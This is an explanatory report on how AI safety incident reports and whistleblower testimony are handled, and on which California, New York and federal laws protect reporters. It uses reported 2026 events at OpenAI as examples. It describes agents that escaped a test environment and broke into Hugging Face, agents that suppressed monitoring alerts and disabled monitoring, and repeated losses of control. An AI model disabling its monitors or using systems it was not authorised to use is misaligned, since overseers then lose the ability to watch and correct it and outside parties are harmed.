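# Whether AI safety reports and whistleblower testimony stay usable when the reporter is needed again

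## What happens to a safety report after it is filed, and when is its author needed again?

People who build and test AI systems are often the first to see a model misbehave or a safeguard fail, and some of them report it. They may write to a manager, file a form with a regulator, brief a legislator or call a journalist. A report can start an inquiry that ends in court months or years later. By then the author is usually needed again to explain what a sentence meant, confirm that a document is genuine or repeat the account under oath. Sometimes the author cannot or will not return, and how useful the report still is then depends mostly on what investigators want to do with it.

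Here, a reporter is a person who reports a danger, not a journalist. A safety incident report is a record of an AI system's harmful or unauthorised behaviour, or of a failed safeguard. A company can file one about itself, and no individual has to vouch for it. A whistleblower disclosure comes from a person, usually an insider. It is a protected disclosure if its content, its recipient and the reporter's belief in it meet the terms of a statute. The employer then may not lawfully retaliate for it by dismissing, demoting, threatening or suing the reporter. Testimony is a statement under oath in a legal proceeding, where the other side can question the witness. One person may produce all three about the same events.

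Recipients of a safety report differ in what they can do next. A manager can fix the problem or do nothing, and a board can overrule the manager. A regulator or attorney general can demand documents by subpoena. Legislators can hold hearings and pass information on. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that can examine a developer's models or records only with its permission. For example, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records about a hack by its own AI agents, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A journalist can publish but cannot compel anyone to answer. Testimony goes to a court, an administrative judge or a legislative committee.

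### The engineer

In a hypothetical case, an engineer works on safety at a frontier developer in California, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. She notices that monitoring, the software that tracks a model's actions and raises alerts, was switched off during a test. She writes this in an internal channel and later files a report with a state authority, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The company dismisses her, and eighteen months later a lawyer asks her to testify.

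Although the engineer is invented, the state authority's portal is real. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a form that developers and members of the public can use to report critical safety incidents confidentially. The form exists because of SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text.

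What she saw may not be a "critical safety incident" under that statute. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and injury or death from loss of control of a model or from tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The deception clause might apply if the model switched the monitoring off, but no part of the definition fits if a colleague did. Her report could still matter if the company had promised continuous monitoring in its published safety framework, since large developers must comply with their own frameworks.

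A reporter who follows the state's own link to Cal OES also seems to fall outside SB 53's whistleblower protection. The law protects safety staff who disclose to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not those who disclose only to Cal OES. She can still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older and broader statute.

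### From intake to trial

At intake, someone logs the report. A company's intake process may be quite elaborate. OpenAI described escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations in a statement that appears in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for safety staff, to give monthly updates to the person who used it, and to share disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the disclosure accuses.

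The state's form can ask for much less. AGORA's text of the statute lists what it must ask for: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The form need not ask for the names of witnesses or the location of logs, so an engineer who wants investigators to be able to proceed without her should include them anyway. Her former employer may also be filing a report, since a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

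Triage, the decision about which reports deserve staff time, usually happens without the reporter. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, listed the triage of incident information among the design choices California had yet to make. The state's first aggregated figures are not due until 2027.

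The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, offers a longer record, having run a whistleblower programme since 2011. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the SEC (2024) described a triage office with 22 attorneys that had processed over 40,000 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2023. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 whistleblower tips in that year, some 12,000 of them from two people. With volumes like these, a reporter who saves the details for a later conversation may never have one, so the first report has to be sufficient by itself. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), tips that name individuals, give particular examples or point to non-public documents are more likely to reach investigators.

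The demands on the reporter grow during an investigation. The SEC describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions to staff, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped them prepare subpoenas. In another case, joint whistleblowers met with staff many times. The engineer would face similar questions, such as which test run it was, who had permission to turn the monitoring off, and what the project nickname in her message refers to. An attorney general can obtain logs without her, but has to know which logs to ask for.

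In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California's Attorney General opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The state says it received little beyond public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. An insider might have helped the state request specific files, which would be harder to answer with public material, but it is hard to know from outside whether this would have changed the response.

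Enforcement begins when an agency acts on its findings with a penalty, an order or a lawsuit. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. At this stage, the reporter may have to sign a sworn statement or check the agency's version of events against their own memory. Some cases can reach enforcement based on company documents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and the complaint draws on OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

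At trial, the reporter may have to appear in person, identify documents and submit to cross-examination. Identifying documents is part of authentication, which means showing that a document is what someone claims it is. A reporter who has stayed confidential until then may also be identified. The SEC warns that in a court or administrative proceeding it may have to produce documents that reveal a whistleblower's identity.

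The engineer's complaint about the dismissal is a separate case from the report about monitoring. Many federal retaliation complaints go to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. No federal statute specific to AI workers existed when Grassley introduced his AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. His bill would send their complaints to the Labor Department as well, as Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Under its intake rules, OSHA closes a complaint that raises safety concerns but alleges no retaliation. The report about monitoring can therefore continue if the complaint about the dismissal fails, and vice versa.

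OSHA's *What to Expect During a Whistleblower Investigation* describes the steps that follow a retaliation complaint. OSHA interviews the employee, the employer submits a written defence, and each side can rebut the other. Both sides should keep emails, notes, phone logs and meeting minutes. OSHA then issues findings, and under most of the statutes it administers, either side can take the case to an administrative law judge.

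These steps are slow enough to make the engineer's 18 months realistic. The DOL Office of Inspector General (2021) sampled whistleblower complaints from 2010 to 2018 and found that 88% of the investigations overran their statutory time limits, by 634 days on average. According to JD Supra, OSHA docketed 3,352 complaints in 2025, up from a yearly average of 3,027 from 2018 through 2023, and had about 114 staff on the programme. GAO found that in fiscal 2007 the judge's stage added about nine months, and further review took anywhere from 30 days to over five years. These figures are for retaliation cases. A safety case can start faster, as California's did four months after the hack, but a suit is filed long before witnesses are heard.

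### Lead, ground for action, evidence

A report is easiest to use as a lead, because it only has to point to something investigators can check. They need not trust the author, know the author's name or show the report to anyone. Luskin calls insiders' information a "roadmap for discovery" for enforcement agencies, and attributes nearly $53 billion to whistleblower tips, around 70% of the civil funds that the US recovered in fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. That sum credits each tip with the whole recovery, so it doesn't measure how much the tips contributed, but it does suggest how often cases begin with one. The SEC says that a tip that doesn't open an investigation may still prompt an examination of a firm or add new information to an existing case.

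A report needs more support to justify official action, because an agency has to give reasons for a search, sanction or lawsuit. The agency will ask how the author learned the facts and look for corroboration, meaning independent evidence that supports the account. How strong the evidence must be depends on the step. OSHA's investigators ask whether there is reasonable cause to believe that an employer broke the law. An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show by a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not, that the protected disclosure contributed to the employer's action.

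A safety report is hardest to use as evidence in court, because a judge must first admit it, and hearsay rules often exclude a written account whose author is absent. Hearsay is a statement made outside the hearing and offered as proof of what it says.

Suppose the engineer disappears after filing. A jury may never hear her statement about the monitoring, so the report may fail as evidence, but it can still be useful as a lead. If she gave the date and the test run, the Attorney General can demand the alert logs for that run, and an employee who maintains them can vouch for them. The state can then use the logs to prove that monitoring was off.

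The logs may not show why a safeguard was off, who approved it or whether anyone had objected. California accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Documents tend to give only partial proof of what people knew, so a missing reporter probably weakens a case most on questions of knowledge and intent. A vague report can still become strong evidence if its author is willing to testify, because the author can supply what the report left out.

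### How cooperation is lost

Later cooperation is anything investigators ask of a reporter after the first report, from a quick clarification to testimony in court. The simplest way to lose it is to have no way of reaching the reporter. In September 2026, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Investigators can ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions only if there is a return channel. The SEC requires anonymous tipsters who want an award to act through a lawyer, whom its staff can contact. Agencies also may not wait long for a reply. OSHA's investigations manual lets staff close a retaliation complaint if the employee does not respond to reasonable attempts at contact, which include allowing 48 hours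 for an answer. The employee then has ten days, or the rest of the filing period if that is longer, to revive it.

An engineer who has been dismissed can still be reached, but she loses access to her accounts, her logs, the dashboard she remembers and the colleagues she could have asked. The records may survive, because a company that reasonably anticipates an investigation or a lawsuit may have to preserve them, as Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* advises. The company's lawyers can also use the dismissal to question her motives, especially if the company says it dismissed her for misconduct.

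A contract can silence someone who still remembers the facts and wants to talk. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing specified information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even with public facts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The company backed down after press coverage, but someone with less money or publicity might well have signed.

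Fear can silence a report's author, and the witnesses who could have corroborated it, even when no document forbids them to speak. KJZZ reported that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 warned of a chilling effect on their remaining colleagues. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, and the researchers said that was a pretext.

The parties to an OSHA complaint may settle at any point in the investigation if the agency approves, and the employee then has little reason to keep answering questions about the old job. Ending a complaint or no longer cooperating in this way is a withdrawal, which implies nothing about whether the account was true. A retraction does more damage because the reporter now says the earlier account was wrong. The engineer's message in the internal channel would stand as she wrote it if she withdrew, but if she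 retracted, investigators would have two contradictory statements from her, and the company's lawyers would quote the later one.

Death rules out every further question. Investigators are left with whatever the reporter had already written down, sworn to or shown to somebody else.

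## What happened to the OpenAI researchers dismissed in 2026, and to what they knew?

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around 1 October 2026. At least two of them had worked on the company's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, which California was investigating at the time. All three have kept speaking publicly, so investigators have mainly lost the access these witnesses had to people and files.

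### Warnings before the breach

Some months before July 2026, two other OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The New York Times saw the messages, and DT Next published its account as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The two employees told the Times that no new security protocols followed, and that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, which the company had brushed aside or acted on too slowly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised that it needed to move faster.

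The evidence for the emails and the executives' answer is fairly strong, because journalists read them. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' word. The Times did not name the two employees, and nothing in its account connects them to the three researchers.

### The breach and the outside inquiry

The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July lasted about two and a half days. California puts the number of agents involved at about 700, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, the Associated Press reported.

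In August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas led dozens of members of Congress in demanding more information from OpenAI. Their letter asked whether the company had monitored the agents, and about reports that models under evaluation ran on a separate system with no monitoring by default (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The two employees had written about something similar in emails that were not yet public. OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later, Casar called the reply insufficient, partly because the company had not released the logs, according to a statement from his office.

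OpenAI also allowed an inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. The inquiry's scope caused friction inside the company. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. METR contracted Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help read the logs. Korbak says he and Greenblatt communicated on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. METR published its report in late August.

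### The search for a leak

By then a separate argument was under way about how much of a model's reasoning humans should be able to read. Current models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought", which researchers check for signs of misbehaviour. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper that argued for keeping this reasoning readable. In summer 2026, AI workers were discussing new designs that could reason for longer and write less down.

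Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version with company secrets removed.

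On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, which deletes messages after a fixed time.

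A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Korbak wrote in a post that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building (quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026).

Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him. OpenAI has published no evidence that he or any of the three was the source.

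### Two accounts of the dismissals

In its first statement, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures and broken the trust their work required. On 9 October the company added that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. In a memo OpenAI shared with the press, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

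The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's leadership, which Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes at length. In the letter, they deny being the source for The Information and say they acted "within the working norms of the time". They also write that they coordinated with board members and top executives on their contacts with outsiders.

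The three report different explanations from OpenAI. Korbak says the company told him he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, which was his job, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had the access for recruiting work, had asked IT to remove it nearly a year earlier, and opened one sensitive message by mistake in September, which she reported at once. All three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

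Korbak believes the real reason for the dismissals was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni believes the company dismissed the researchers for putting safety above its near-term interests.

Much of the sequence is undisputed: there was a leak investigation, security staff looked at the phones, Korbak and Greenblatt used Signal, and Wang opened an email that was not meant for her. It is still unknown what the three allegedly disclosed, to whom, and against which rule. According to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had violated. OpenAI's position on Wang is especially hard to follow, because the spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

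The timing of the dismissals has made people suspicious. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) point out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent evaluator. But some evidence from the same weeks fits OpenAI's account better. Korbak had posted that he was happy to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. DT Next also reports that the company shelved a new model a few days before the dismissals because of concerns its researchers had raised.

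Both accounts may also be partly right. If Balesni had permission to speak to Greenblatt but not to use Signal, he could honestly believe he was following the rules, and the company could just as honestly believe he was breaking them. A written authorisation, if one exists, would probably settle more than either side's public statements have. The blogger thezvi concedes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying so little about former employees. The vagueness still hurts the three as witnesses, because they cannot rebut an accusation nobody has spelled out, and a lawyer can bring it up whenever they testify.

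### The letter from Congress

On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with 11 groups of questions and asked for answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

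In the letter, Casar calls the three "apparent whistleblowers", though they mostly describe themselves as people who were doing their jobs. Whether what they said inside the company counts as a protected disclosure depends on the statute.

The lawmakers also raised the two employees' warnings about monitoring, citing the Times, and complained that OpenAI's August reply had left them out. A congressional letter is only a request, so OpenAI could choose which questions to answer. The lawmakers had no way to notice the omission until insiders talked to a newspaper. Neither OpenAI nor Casar's office appears to have published an answer to the October letter.

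On the day of the letter, OpenAI said it had replayed the breach with its new monitors, and that they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This gives the two employees limited support. It suggests that better monitoring could have caught the attack, but OpenAI built these monitors after it knew what the attack looked like. The engineers who ran the tools OpenAI had in the spring are the people to ask whether those tools would have done as well.

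### California's suit

California served its subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September or 1 October (accounts differ), within a day or two of the dismissals. No public evidence connects the two events. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice asked anyone with information about the incident or similar ones to contact it.

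California then sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. It claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and by letting its agents into other organisations' systems without authorisation. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a considerable number of people. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, far below the maximum under SB 53. No court has ruled on these claims.

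The complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), it alleges that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents" and answered the subpoenas with little beyond public material. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found.

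According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. From that total, the state can learn how large the problem is but very little about who knew of each incident or what they did about it.

According to press accounts, the facts in the complaint come mainly from OpenAI's own disclosures, such as its report on agents that disabled monitoring and a later research paper on how supervision gets harder as models improve. Johnson, the Associated Press and IBTimes UK do not mention an insider as a source, though a complaint can leave confidential sources unnamed. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state was still asking for people with relevant information on the day it sued, which suggests the state wants more witnesses.

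The state will probably need them to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It also says the company ignored or missed signs of agents escaping before the July attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The two employees' emails look like more useful evidence of what executives knew beforehand than anything the three researchers have described in public, because the emails predate the breach and went to top executives, who answered them. After the Times report, the state can request the emails by subject even if it never learns who wrote them.

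None of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI for retaliation or testified about the breach. It is not publicly known whether California has subpoenaed them, which it could do without announcing it.

### What the three could still supply

Korbak is probably the most valuable of the three to an investigator. As METR's main technical contact, he should know what the evaluators asked for, what OpenAI refused, and who decided. The published report cannot show this fully because it describes only what the evaluators saw. Korbak could also name the logs the state should request.

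Balesni also worked on the breach investigation. He can identify the board member and the senior executive with whom he says he discussed the proposal on readable reasoning, and the Slack channel where the chief scientist could have seen the earlier proposal. These conversations came after the breach or concerned future designs, so they are less relevant to what OpenAI knew in the spring. They could be relevant to California's request for court orders, where the question is whether the company's current practices are safe.

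Accounts differ on whether Wang took part in the breach inquiry. The Indian Express says all three researchers were instrumental in it, while NPR counts only two. Her public statements are mostly about the dismissals and how OpenAI treated dissent. She coined "pacing" to mean a deliberate slowdown of frontier development, and more than a thousand staff at AI companies adopted the term in an open letter in July.

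All of this now comes from memory, and OpenAI's lawyers can question any detail the three get wrong. Some facts only the company can document:

- what the agents did, step by step, and which alerts staff received
- the two employees' emails and the executives' answer
- any written permission for Balesni to speak to Greenblatt
- Wang's request that IT remove her access, and the record of which emails she opened
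- the file of the leak investigation, including anything security staff copied from the phones

Several of these could help the researchers as much as the state. If Wang asked IT to remove her access, there is probably a dated ticket. If OpenAI concluded that the three had leaked something, the file should show what it was.

The Signal chats are harder to recover because Signal deletes a message from both people's phones when the timer runs out. Greenblatt is therefore unlikely to have kept copies either. Any messages that security staff did not read or copy in time may survive only in the memories of the people who wrote them. That makes a leak harder for OpenAI to prove, but it also means the researchers can't produce the messages to show there was none. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and he may well be right that they are common.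 In court he would still have to explain why he used them with someone who was helping to investigate the breach.

METR is the best check on both sides' accounts, since its staff dealt with Korbak directly and may have their own notes of what he told them. It declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. METR's agreement with OpenAI may limit what it can volunteer, but California could subpoena METR as well.

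### Has the case frightened other employees?

The three say it has. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he is in a dispute with the company, but he is also one of the few people frightened colleagues might admit this to.

There is little evidence from anyone else. Two former OpenAI employees, Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry, publicly criticised the dismissals, and Mishkin predicted a chilling effect on dissent, but neither was describing what current staff now do. In the days after the dismissals, thezvi observed that people at OpenAI had offered no comment. Fear would explain the silence, but so would ordinary reluctance to discuss colleagues during a legal dispute.

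Employees have an older case to worry about. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company told him a security memo was a major reason, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. The incident just before his dismissal also involved a document he had shared with outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. His account is also one-sided, but a current employee who hears both stories could reasonably decide that talking to outsiders is risky even with permission.

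ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. So far, then, it has not used the dismissal of the three researchers to pull away from outside evaluators, as they had feared it would. The access is narrower than Altman had promised in September. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. But if such an employee contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a private worry might avoid the evaluators because of this rule alone, so a fall in such contacts would not prove that the dismissals had frightened anyone.

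A count of internal safety reports before and after October would be better evidence, as would an anonymous survey of staff. OpenAI has published neither. Its directors may already have some of the figures from the quarterly updates that SB 53 requires.

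## Which laws protect a reporter who later testifies or assists an investigation?

Whistleblower statutes usually list the acts they protect, and some cover only the first disclosure. Those narrower statutes don't protect a reporter who helps investigators a year later. There is no federal whistleblower statute specifically for AI workers, so the three OpenAI researchers and the hypothetical engineer have to rely on whichever state or securities law covers their reports.

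### California

SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety engineer who reports a disabled monitor qualifies. A colleague who runs the servers and notices the same problem probably does not, and neither does an outside contractor.

A covered employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the report reveals either a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only some kinds of incident count:

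- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53 protects reports of danger only above this threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues criticise, but it also protects a covered employee who reports a breach of the statute, such as a large developer ignoring its own safety framework, however small the likely harm. The definition of a covered employee may be the bigger obstacle for the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring, since nobody has said publicly what their jobs were.

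SB 53 protects "disclosing" information and has no separate clause on testimony. Answering the Attorney General's questions is a disclosure to the Attorney General, so an interview is probably protected. The statute's list of recipients does not obviously cover testimony to a state legislative committee or in a lawsuit between private parties.

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code fills much of this gap. It protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. It also expressly protects "testifying before" a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. A new employer may not punish an employee for having used these rights in a previous job.

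The section still doesn't cover a danger that breaks no law, however grave. It also protects testimony only if the employee reasonably believes there is a violation, which could be awkward for someone who only vouches for the alert logs and has no view on whether anyone broke the law. Employers can still act against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. OpenAI could try that argument against the three researchers, but it would have to identify the secrets.

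### New York

New York's frontier-model statute, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no whistleblower protections for employees. An early version had a whistleblower section, but legislators dropped it before passage.

Employees in New York instead rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. It suits AI safety better than California's general statute in one respect, because it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" as well as reports of illegality. It also covers former employees and individual contractors, and it protects testimony before a public body, including a court. Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer, except in cases such as imminent danger or likely destruction of evidence.

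### Federal securities and witness law

The whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of public companies, their subsidiaries and their contractors. It protects employees who report mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of SEC rules, to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. It also protects employees who testify or assist in a proceeding about an alleged violation, and does not require these witnesses to believe the allegation.

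Few AI safety reports describe fraud. A researcher who reports that a model escaped its test environment is reporting a danger, but may also be reporting fraud if the report says executives hid the escape from shareholders. The act does not cover most staff of privately owned developers, though Google DeepMind's staff work for part of a publicly traded group.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more generous but harder to use. It lets an employee sue directly in federal court for double back pay, and it protects testimony and assistance in SEC investigations and cases. It also covers private employers, so an employee could rely on it if a developer deceived investors about safety.

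The Dodd-Frank Act defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court therefore held unanimously that the act did not protect Paul Somers, a vice president whose company dismissed him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. The SEC's rules now require the employee to report to the SEC in writing before the retaliation. An engineer who follows company policy and tells her manager first can therefore lose Dodd-Frank's protection if the company dismisses her before she writes to the SEC.

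Two other federal laws protect witnesses whatever the subject. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) explains that Sarbanes-Oxley also made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Only prosecutors can bring that charge. An older civil rights statute lets witnesses sue people who conspire to intimidate or injure them over testimony in federal court. In *Haddle v. Garrison* (1998), the Supreme Court held that losing a job can be an injury under this statute, even for an employee the company could otherwise dismiss at will. But conspiracy is hard to prove, and many courts hold that a company cannot conspire with its own managers. The statute also would not normally help a witness in California's case against OpenAI, because that case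 is in state court.

### How the contributing-factor test works

A protected report does not make an employee immune from dismissal. She has to connect the report to what the employer did, and statutes differ in how close the connection must be. The contributing-factor test is among the easiest for employees. Congress put it into an aviation whistleblower law in 2000, and Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same procedure. California has its own version for SB 53 and section 1102.5. In outline it has five steps:

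1. The employee shows that the statute protects what she did. A report to the wrong recipient can end the case here.
2. She shows that the people behind the decision knew of the report or suspected it.
3. She shows that the employer took a forbidden step against her, such as a dismissal or demotion.
4. She shows it is more likely than not that the report contributed to that step. It can be one reason among several.
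5. If she succeeds, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report.

For step four, employees typically point to timing, to messages between managers, or to colleagues who did the same thing and kept their jobs. They do not have to show that the company's stated reason is false, as the California Supreme Court confirmed for section 1102.5 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). At step five, the company must show that it would have dismissed her, not just that it could have, if she had not made the report and everything else had been the same.

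In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a whistleblower suing under Sarbanes-Oxley does not have to prove retaliatory intent. A manager who bears an employee no ill will can still break the law by treating him worse because he reported. Trevor Murray wrote research on commercial mortgage securities for UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew it, and UBS dismissed him in February 2012. A jury found for him and awarded about $900,000. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors they had to find retaliatory intent, the requirement that the Supreme Court later rejected.

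In 2025, thirteen years after Murray's dismissal, the appeals court ordered a new trial, so he still did not get his money. This time the court objected to the jury instruction on step four, which said that a contributing factor is anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The majority thought that a factor must actually contribute to the decision.

Where a statute protects later cooperation, each act of cooperation can count as a new possible cause of retaliation. Suppose the company leaves the engineer alone after her report but demotes her in the week after she speaks to the Attorney General. She can argue that the interview contributed to the demotion, even if her original report is too old to explain the timing. Under a law that protects only the first report, she would have to show that the report itself contributed.

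### A dismissal with two explanations

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising child-safety concerns. Sayidali and colleagues, citing the Wall Street Journal, report that OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not because of the issues she had raised. She denies discriminating against him.

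Her case might fail at the first step, before the question of motive arose. A child-safety objection to a product is unlikely to concern a catastrophic risk, and section 1102.5 would protect it only if she reasonably believed the launch would break a law. If she passed that step, she would easily satisfy the next two, assuming the executives she argued with also decided to dismiss her.

The timing favours her at step four, because a jury can infer a connection from a gap of a few weeks. But safety managers often object to launches, so almost any dismissal of one will come soon after an objection. OpenAI could also say that it dismissed her when it did because of when the male employee complained.

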